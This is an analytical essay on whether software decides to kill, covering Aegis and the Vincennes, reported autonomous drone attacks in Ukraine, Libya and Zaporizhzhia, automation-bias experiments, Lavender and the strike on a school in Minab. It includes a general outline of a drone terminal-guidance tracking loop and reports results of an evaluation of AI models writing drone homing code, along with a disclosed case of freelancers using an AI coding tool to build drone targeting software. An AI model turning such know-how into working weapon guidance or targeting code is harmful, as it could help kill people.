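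Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. He had planned to shoot at 20 nautical miles but waited, and the missiles were launched when the airliner was 10 miles away. Navy medical experts thought stress had led crew members to fit the data to the attack they expected, which the experts called "scenario fulfillment". The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry recommended no disciplinary action.

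The inquiry judged that Aegis had performed excellently, but the way it presented information made the crew's mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended studying how they could show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in software development contribute to military accidents. Crowe's recommendation supports this argument for the Vincennes, because a system can record an altitude correctly and still not show it to the person who needs it.

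According to the inquiry, Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and Crowe wrote that without the mistaken report of an F-14, the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". In automatic mode, the airliner's fate would have depended on the conditions that the crew had written. Aegis would have shot it down under a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching, but not under a rule limited to fast objects just above the waves, because the airliner was at 13,500 feet.

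Better equipment has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The U.S. Navy blamed poor integrated training, weak cohesion in the carrier group and crew members' failure to challenge errors firmly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators also cited failed equipment.

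### Whether these weapons make the decision

This history refutes the prediction that engineers will never let software decide to kill only if the software in these weapons decides to fire. One view is that it only carries out a human decision. A captain who sets a Phalanx gun to fire automatically wants it to shoot every approaching missile, so the software no more decides to fire than a thermostat decides that a house should be warm.

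This is persuasive as long as the gun fires at the targets the captain intended. It is less persuasive for the F/A-18, because the officer had not decided to fire at anything. He gave an order to prepare, and the software's classification of a false track was enough to launch a missile. Nobody had decided whether to fire at that track, although somebody had earlier decided to use automatic mode.

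The other view is that the weapons make the go/no-go decision themselves, as the tank-hunting drone does, because no person has approved the shot at that particular object. This view is better for testing a prediction about engineers, because they could have required a button press for every launch, as they did in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, but deliberately wrote software that fires without one. An unqualified prediction that engineers would never delegate the decision was therefore wrong by the end of the 1970s.

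The prediction fails even if it covers only offensive weapons, because Harpy seeks out enemy radars. It also fails if it allows software to attack only machines with nobody inside, because Patriot can shoot down piloted aircraft and CAPTOR was built to sink crewed submarines. A narrower prediction could still hold, that engineers will not let software pick out individual people to attack. None of these four weapons picks out individuals, although an anti-personnel mine explodes under whoever steps on it.

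The record fits narrow delegation much better. Engineers let software make the decision when a target had a distinctive signature, such as a radar pulse or the sound of a submarine, and they often gave operators more control when targets were harder to tell apart. They may have done so out of restraint or because of technical limits. Software in the 1980s could not reliably recognise a tank in a camera image, so the absence of tank-hunting drones at the time is weak evidence that engineers would have refused to build them.

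## Reports of autonomous attacks in current wars

Software that recognises a vehicle in a camera image now runs on a computer costing a few hundred dollars. If engineers in the 1980s held back only because they lacked the technology, some engineers should by now have built drones that find their own targets. According to several reports, some have, and the drones have killed people. The evidence is much weaker than for Phalanx or Patriot, because it comes from a manufacturer, one side's officials or wreckage. None of these cases resembles Israel's Lavender, which listed people for officers to approve.

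### The swarm near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in Ukraine two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, owner of a Ukrainian drone company, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. In the account summarised by Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. A later article in the same journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

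Kokhanovskyy said the crew chose an area and switched the drones to "Terminator mode". After that, the crew had no video and could not call the drones back. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, in the version given by AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Taken literally, this means that the software did not need to tell a rifleman from a medic or a civilian, and that the crew relied on nobody else being in the area. The crew limited where the drones could strike, and the batteries limited for how long, but almost anything there could be a target. If the account is true, engineers have already let software pick out individual people to attack, which none of the older weapons did.

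The account depends on one man who sells drones and may gain from the publicity. The many articles about the test add little support because they repeat his interview. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the account. The drones sent back no video, so someone must have counted the dead another way, perhaps using footage from a reconnaissance drone. Such footage could show two men dying without showing which target the software had selected.

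One reason to believe Kokhanovskyy is that his story is awkward for the government whose embassy hosted the event. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine officially does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement, and that it bans AI during the final stage of an interception. The ban is hard to reconcile with the homing software now common on Ukrainian drones, so either it is narrower than the journal describes or units ignore it.

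AVBrief reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. It may have stopped because of the official policy, or because the result was disappointing, since ten drones killed two men. According to Small Wars Journal, he is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that still requires a person at the last step. If both accounts are right, he required a person for a defensive weapon but not for one that hunted soldiers, which is the opposite of what most arguments for narrow delegation would support.

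### The earlier claim from Libya

Several headlines called the Bakhmut test the first time autonomous drones had killed people, but a similar claim had circulated for five years. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli, Libya, had pursued a retreating army in 2020 with drones and with autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

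The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and it gave no evidence that those in Libya were choosing their own targets. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button. The report is reasonable evidence that a drone advertised as having autonomous functions reached a battlefield in 2020. Whether anyone used those functions to select a target remains in dispute.

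### How jamming moves the decision into the drone

Most small attack drones need a radio link until impact, and they are most likely to lose it in the last part of the flight. Jammers tend to be close to what they protect, and a diving drone may drop behind trees or a hill that block the pilot's signal. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that loses its link 400 metres from the target is about 14 seconds from impact.

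Terminal guidance covers those seconds. On current Ukrainian drones, the operator locks on to a target and software flies the last few hundred metres, according to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The process typically runs as follows:

1. The pilot finds the target on the video feed and marks it with a box.
2. The software stores the pattern of pixels inside the box and looks for it in the next frame. A gyroscope measures how the drone has turned, which helps the software to predict where in the image the pattern will be.
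3. From the changes between frames, the software estimates where the target is and where it is heading.
4. It steers towards the point where the drone and the target should meet, and repeats these steps many times a second until impact.

A person has chosen the target, so the software is not deciding whether to attack. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack after the link fails.

Anthropic tested how well AI models could write software of this kind for a simulated drone. The code had to guide the drone from 300 to 450 metres away into a vehicle already marked in the first frame. Code from the best model, Claude Opus 5, hit a brightly coloured parked car on 80 per cent of launches and a moving one on 47 per cent. The rate fell to 8 per cent with a drab vehicle, and no model's code could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it. The models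 had only a dozen launches to improve their code, so experienced engineers may do much better. The results still show which conditions make even a marked target hard to follow.

It is harder for software to find a target than to follow one that a pilot has marked. The simulated camera was 640 pixels wide with a 50-degree field of view. At 400 metres, it would take in a scene about 370 metres across, so each pixel would cover nearly 60 centimetres. A car would be about eight pixels long, and a standing person would be narrower than one pixel. Software can follow a marked target that is eight pixels long, but it has little basis for judging whether those pixels show an army truck or a civilian van. A drone that searches for targets itself has to fly closer or carry a better camera.

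Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that if the link fails before the pilot has marked a target, the drone has only the instructions people gave it before launch. If those instructions contain the coordinates or a picture of a particular bridge, a person has still chosen the target. This works badly for a truck, which will have moved by the time the drone arrives. To hit moving targets without a link, engineers have to give the drone a description of a class of object and let the software choose one. Jamming therefore creates the strongest pressure to delegate when the target is mobile, which is also when the commander knows least about what will be near it.

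Both armies in Ukraine also counter jamming without delegating the decision to software, by flying drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. A jammer cannot interrupt the cable, so a human pilot can see the target and change course until impact. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. An army that chooses autonomous search over cable does so for more range, more drones per pilot or a lower price.

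### The V2U

In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence published a description of the Russian V2U, a drone that it says can search for and select targets by itself (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). The drone takes off from a catapult and carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead. Its computer is thought to compare the camera's view of the ground with stored images, which would let it navigate where satellite signals are jammed. If the V2U can select its own targets, it could keep searching after losing contact with its pilot, whereas a drone with only terminal guidance needs the pilot to mark a target before contact is lost.

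The V2U also carries a mobile-internet router with a Ukrainian SIM card, which lets a pilot fly it by hand. When a V2U hits a truck, a person may therefore have chosen that truck on a screen. Knowing from its design what the drone may be able to do isn't enough to establish who made the decision in a particular attack.

In May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected captured V2U drones, reported that seven V2Us had attacked Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. He said that they formed a circle before diving, and that colours painted on their wings helped them recognise one another. He believed that the drones had detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a nearby market, and had selected them as targets.

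Long War Journal offers two explanations if the targets were civilian and the drones did choose them. The software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or it may have been programmed to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them. A Russian operator may instead have watched remotely over the mobile network and chosen the targets. The last two explanations would involve human decisions rather than a software failure. Beskrestnov's account does not show which explanation is correct.

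### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is the attack of 6 July 2026 on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August, which drew on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the main findings.

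The drone was a Molniya, a cheap Russian model shaped like a small aeroplane, and it flew in a group of about six. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. Investigators found that they contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which are civilian robotics modules. The data was unencrypted, so the experts could see the terrain images that the drone used to stay on course. They could also read code that they said showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

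The lack of antennas is good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable would not need antennas either, but investigators would probably have noticed its spool of cable.

Operators apparently chose the petrol station before launch and left the software to pick the final target there, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching a tank, killing the three people, whom the software had not selected as targets.

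The software also had less to decide than "fully autonomous" suggests. Under American policy, a weapon is still semi-autonomous if an operator selects a group of targets and the software picks one of them. The propane tanks at one station are arguably such a group. Since the 1980s, cruise missiles have compared camera images with stored pictures to find buildings that people had chosen. The drone would fit the autonomous category better if it could attack any propane tank it came across, for example at the wrong station after a navigation error. Whether it could depends on how tightly its software restricted the search to the station's location.

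It is also somewhat uncertain which drone the evidence came from. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. Meduza notes that the newspaper's article shows no remains of the fatal drone, so the conclusion about that drone relies on the word of Ukrainian investigators and on its similarity to the others. That is a reasonable basis, since all of them came in the same series of attacks, but Ukraine is a party to the war and no neutral laboratory appears to have examined the remains.

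The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Her wording describes the drone's equipment but leaves open how much the software decided.

### Russian freelancers and the "person" class

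In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a different Russian project, which it did not link to the Zaporizhzhia drone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a small team, probably freelancers, who began using its programming tool Claude Code in mid-May to write software for a swarm of attack drones. A small language model on board would decide whether to attack, observe or return. Another program would steer the drone into its target and send the command to detonate.

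The team designed the system to select targets and detonate without a human in the loop, and one of its target classes was "person". They trained the recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine and classified Russian equipment as "friendly" rather than "enemy". They tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code on to circuit boards, but this was well short of a working weapon. Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, banned the accounts.

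This case is better evidence of what engineers intend than any wreckage, though it is not evidence about combat, because Anthropic could see the work as it happened and the developers had to write the "person" class deliberately. The developers were not a major arms company. Of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the group, eight did only ordinary freelance work. The developers said they had money from Russia's defence ministry and a state research foundation, but Anthropic could not verify this. If a team like this can get as far as testing on hardware, refusals by large companies will do little to stop others from writing such software.

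### Whether anyone has fielded full autonomy

Bondar and Mande write in a CSIS paper that no one has fielded end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but they also describe Russia as fielding fully autonomous systems. Definitions explain most of this apparent contradiction. End-to-end autonomy is a more demanding standard than full autonomy, and Russia's V2U drone may meet only the lower standard.

According to Ukrainian accounts, the V2U can navigate without GPS and find targets, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Long War Journal's description does not suggest that it also plans its own route or chooses how to strike, which CSIS would require for end-to-end autonomy.

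The table applies the American categories to the four kinds of drone, taking the reports about them at face value.

| Drone | Who chooses the object to hit | Can a person intervene after launch? | US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drone with terminal guidance | The pilot | Yes, until the link fails | Semi-autonomous |
| Zaporizhzhia Molniya | Software, at a petrol station chosen by operators | Apparently not | Arguable |
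| V2U | Software, or a pilot over the mobile network | Yes, if it has a signal | Autonomous |
| Bakhmut quadcopters | Software, in an area chosen by the crew | No | Autonomous |

A second conflict concerns numbers, and definitions do not resolve it. Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day. At 40 a day, Russia would use more than 14,000 in a year. Meduza wrote in August 2026 that armies had so far used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen. These accounts cannot both be right if most V2Us were choosing their own targets throughout that period. Pilots may have selected most of the targets over the mobile network, Russia may have used far fewer V2Us after May 2025, or the selection software may have worked too poorly for Russian units to rely on it.

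### What investigators can and cannot recover

To establish who or what the software selected, investigators would need the drone's last camera images and a record of how the software classified them. An explosion usually destroys both. The code on a surviving computer can show that the drone was able to attack trucks, but if it hit the ground between a truck and a man, investigators cannot tell from the crater which of them it was aiming at. Castellanos-Jankiewicz considers it impossible to verify what drones saw or targeted on jammed missions, though it is possible when a drone lands intact and its data is readable. Because those drones failed, the best evidence about the software comes from attacks in which it may have performed worse than usual.

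It is sometimes easier to determine whether a drone had a link to a pilot than whether a person chose its target. A drone with neither antennas nor a cable had no link. A router in a V2U shows only that a pilot could have been connected. Records from the Ukrainian mobile network might show whether the drone's SIM card was sending video at the time, but not whether the person watching chose the target.

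Nobody outside the Russian and Ukrainian armies can say how often software makes the decision to attack. Ukrainian officials have good reason to publicise Russian autonomous drones and to say little about their own, and manufacturers may exaggerate what their products did. Small Wars Journal notes that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations easier to deny. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that autonomous attacks are rare.

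Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, gave the most useful testimony about Ukraine's intentions when he said that its armed forces were testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza. No deaths have been reported in these tests. Ukraine can acknowledge them without contradicting its official position, since testing a weapon is not the same as fielding it. But the prediction that engineers will keep the decision with people is about what they build, and by Fedorov's account Ukrainian engineers have built at least a trial version of a weapon that takes the decision away from people.

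## Whether human approval catches mistakes

A rule that a person must approve each shot prevents a wrongful strike only if that person can recognise a bad target and stop the attack. If the manufacturer's account of the Bakhmut drones is true, nobody had the chance to do either, but an officer who approved every target the drones selected would not have saved anyone either. Researchers have begun to measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, and the results vary widely, partly depending on how much the person can check.

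### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

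| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or hold fire reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with them, the online participants' final answers were less accurate than chance. But people in both experiments showed some caution, as they were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

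The participants had some reason to trust the robot. Most felt unsure of what they had seen, the online group rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and nobody learned during the task whether any answer had been right. They could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory. Holbrook and colleagues also point out that the task bears no resemblance to real military targeting and that they did not recruit soldiers. The experiments are good evidence that human approval is a poor safeguard when the approver cannot check the machine's judgement, but weaker evidence about officers who can.

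### Tests in which people could check

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Respondents then received advice, sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. They did so in 23 per cent of rounds. The estimated chance of switching on the AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those who knew a little, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, because some people switched to the right answer.

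Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Judging by the totals, these percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, and so understate how often respondents followed wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

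The study found that both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and it calls this algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of machines. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include people who kept a first answer that was already right. The groups are also hard to compare, since the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

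Australian officer cadets seem to have ignored software-style labels when deciding whether to fire. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The cadets controlled a remote gun and had orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and with so few participants the study could have missed a modest effect.

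In the same experiment, cadets made errors they could have avoided by heeding the machine. In the clearer footage of one scenario, the published estimates imply that cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when the stranger held a camera. They wrongly shot the stranger in the remaining camera cases, and correct labels did not detectably reduce these errors.

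The largest study with military participants, *Black Box Warfare*, also found distrust of software. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many bystanders might die. Giving them more detail closed the gap. Schneier (2026) reproduces the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support*, and Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*.

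These results count against the claim that soldiers will always rubber-stamp what a computer recommends. But a lower approval rate doesn't show that officers are catching mistakes, since a suspicious officer may reject good and bad targets alike. More detail improves the decision only if the detail is accurate.

Having the evidence on the screen is not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. They could see the image the whole time, but a mammogram is much harder to read than the outline of a wing,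 and is probably closer in difficulty to a blurred shape under trees.

One proposed remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites early evidence that this reduces overreliance. But it is not enough on its own, because Holbrook's participants also answered first and then reversed most of the answers the robot disputed.

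All these studies leave out fear, exhaustion, superiors who want results, and the knowledge that a refusal may let an enemy escape. Most of these pressures would probably make checking worse, though real consequences might make officers more careful than volunteers at a computer.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known account of hurried approval in war concerns Israel's Lavender program in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. By this account, the army knew the program was wrong about one time in ten, yet officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

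The Israeli military, which calls Lavender a database, denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal for Jewish lawyers, states that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, which could be true even if the commander spent 20 seconds on it.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. That would shift the blame to commanders, but the problem would remain. Commanders who lower the confidence needed to mark someone as a militant add innocent people to the list before any analyst looks at it, which leaves the analysts more mistakes to find.

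If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. A check on whether the target was a man could remove only the women among them. A hundred officers spending ten minutes on each name could have reviewed the whole list in about eight working days. The 20 seconds reportedly spent on each name would therefore reflect how much the army valued checking as well as how many names the software produced.

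### The Iran campaign and the school in Minab

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, although President Trump had told agencies the day before the campaign began to stop using the company's products. "Orchestrate" could mean anything from summarising intelligence to proposing targets.

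The military also relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other intelligence to help staff find and process targets. Citing a Bloomberg report, Kahn and colleagues write that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They also write that in earlier work with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

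Early in the campaign, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Minab. NOTUS reports that the school had been labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics have linked the strike to the military's use of AI, and that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

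The United States hit the school by mistake, and press reports consistently describe heavy use of AI in the campaign. The outdated record is a reported explanation for the mistake. Nobody has publicly established that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, that either could have spotted the error, or that an officer approved the strike without time to check the target.

Old data could have caused this strike without any AI. An analyst who trusted the record would have made the same mistake as a program that read it. AI may still have contributed indirectly, if the campaign moved too fast for anyone to compare the record with a recent photograph. But a program that made this comparison automatically might have prevented the strike.

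The Defense Department's assurance that a human is always in the loop may well have been true at Minab. But if the person who approved the strike saw only the label "military facility", the approval could not have protected the school.

### A Ranger officer's mistake

People also approve wrongful attacks when no AI is involved. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos approved an attack in which his men fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. By then his men had taken several casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke from a burning ammunition cache was drifting up the ridge. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

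Ramos had the authority to refuse, and the reports from his snipers and machine gunners matched the radio intercepts, but these sources were less independent than they seemed. The intercepts showed that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in, but they didn't show that the figures in the snipers' scopes were the enemy. They may also have led the snipers and gunners to expect an attack and to interpret what they saw to fit, much as the crew of the Vincennes did with their data.

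Agreement between sources is reassuring only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose three sources are each wrong one time in ten. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong only once in a thousand cases. But if a shared expectation misleads all of them one time in twenty, they will agree on a mistake at least that often.

The case is better support for Ramos's proposal that software should flag contradictions than for his view that people should keep making the lethal decisions in close combat. It also shows that a human decision can provide accountability without preventing the error, since Ramos could answer for the shots but the two Rangers were still wounded.

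### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer stops a mistaken strike only if several things all go right. They must look at the target properly, have evidence that would expose the mistake, notice it, and refuse in time for the refusal to count. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chances of these are 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given that the earlier ones have gone right. The share of mistakes the reviewer stops is then

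0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.32

If the reviewer sees only the record that misled the software, the second figure might fall to 0.05, and they would stop about 3 per cent of mistakes. Even a reviewer who did everything else perfectly would stop only 5 per cent. An army that gives its officers more time but no new information will therefore gain very little.

Independent information means something the software did not use, or at least the original evidence instead of a label. For a building, this could be a photograph taken that morning. The reviewer may also need to know which options the software left out, because the system may have narrowed them before the commander knew there was a choice. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap". It differs from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends.

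Authority to refuse a strike depends on the organisation. An officer may have a "reject" button and still expect trouble for using it, especially if superiors measure performance by the number of strikes. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures can require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with senior officers rather than an individual's bias. The system must also hold fire when nobody answers, so that a strike isn't approved by default when a reviewer is too busy to respond.

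Software could make these conditions easier to meet. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which software handles technical detail and people have more time for questions such as whether an attack is lawful. But the army could use the time saved to attack more targets instead.

### One officer and a thousand targets

An officer who had to approve 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each if they worked 24 hours without a break, or 43 seconds in a 12-hour shift. In that time, the officer would have to read the file, look at the imagery, consider who else might be there and record a decision. The table shows how many officers the army would need if it allowed more time for each target.

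| Time for each target | Targets one officer can check in 12 hours | Officers needed for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 43 seconds | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 72 | 14 |
| 30 minutes | 24 | 42 |

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 targets are mistakes, and that a ten-minute check catches 80 per cent of the mistakes among the targets checked. Fourteen officers could check every target and would catch 16 mistakes. One officer who checked 72 targets at random and approved the rest unseen would catch about one. An officer who refused to approve anything unchecked would let through no more than one mistake on average, but would also hold up 928 strikes. Few commanders would tolerate that delay for long when they could assign 13 more officers.

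The army could use software to send the officer only the riskiest targets, such as those near homes. That would help when the software had good data on the surroundings. It would not have helped with a school recorded as a military facility, because the software would have relied on the same record.

These figures do not show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. Many officers would have shared the work, and planners can examine fixed sites such as air bases months before a war. Early review allows far more time for each target, but the information can go out of date. A building that an analyst checked carefully two years ago may since have become a school, so someone has to check again shortly before the strike.

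Attacking a large number of targets causes harm even if every target is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Over a year, the AI system would find about 180 times as many, and a reviewer who asked only whether each attack was lawful would have no reason to refuse any of them. Shereshevsky suggests setting stricter limits on civilian harm in strikes that rely on such systems, or allowing those strikes only against high-value targets.

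Better software also makes the reviewer's job harder. If 98 per cent of the targets are correct, the reviewer sees 49 correct ones for every mistake and has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The reviewer would then catch a smaller share of the mistakes, although the software would make fewer.

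An army could measure how well its officers catch mistakes by adding targets it knows to be wrong to the queue during exercises and counting how many the officers reject. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons on to their monitors. The army could also gradually increase the number of requests to find the point at which officers start to miss the wrong targets.
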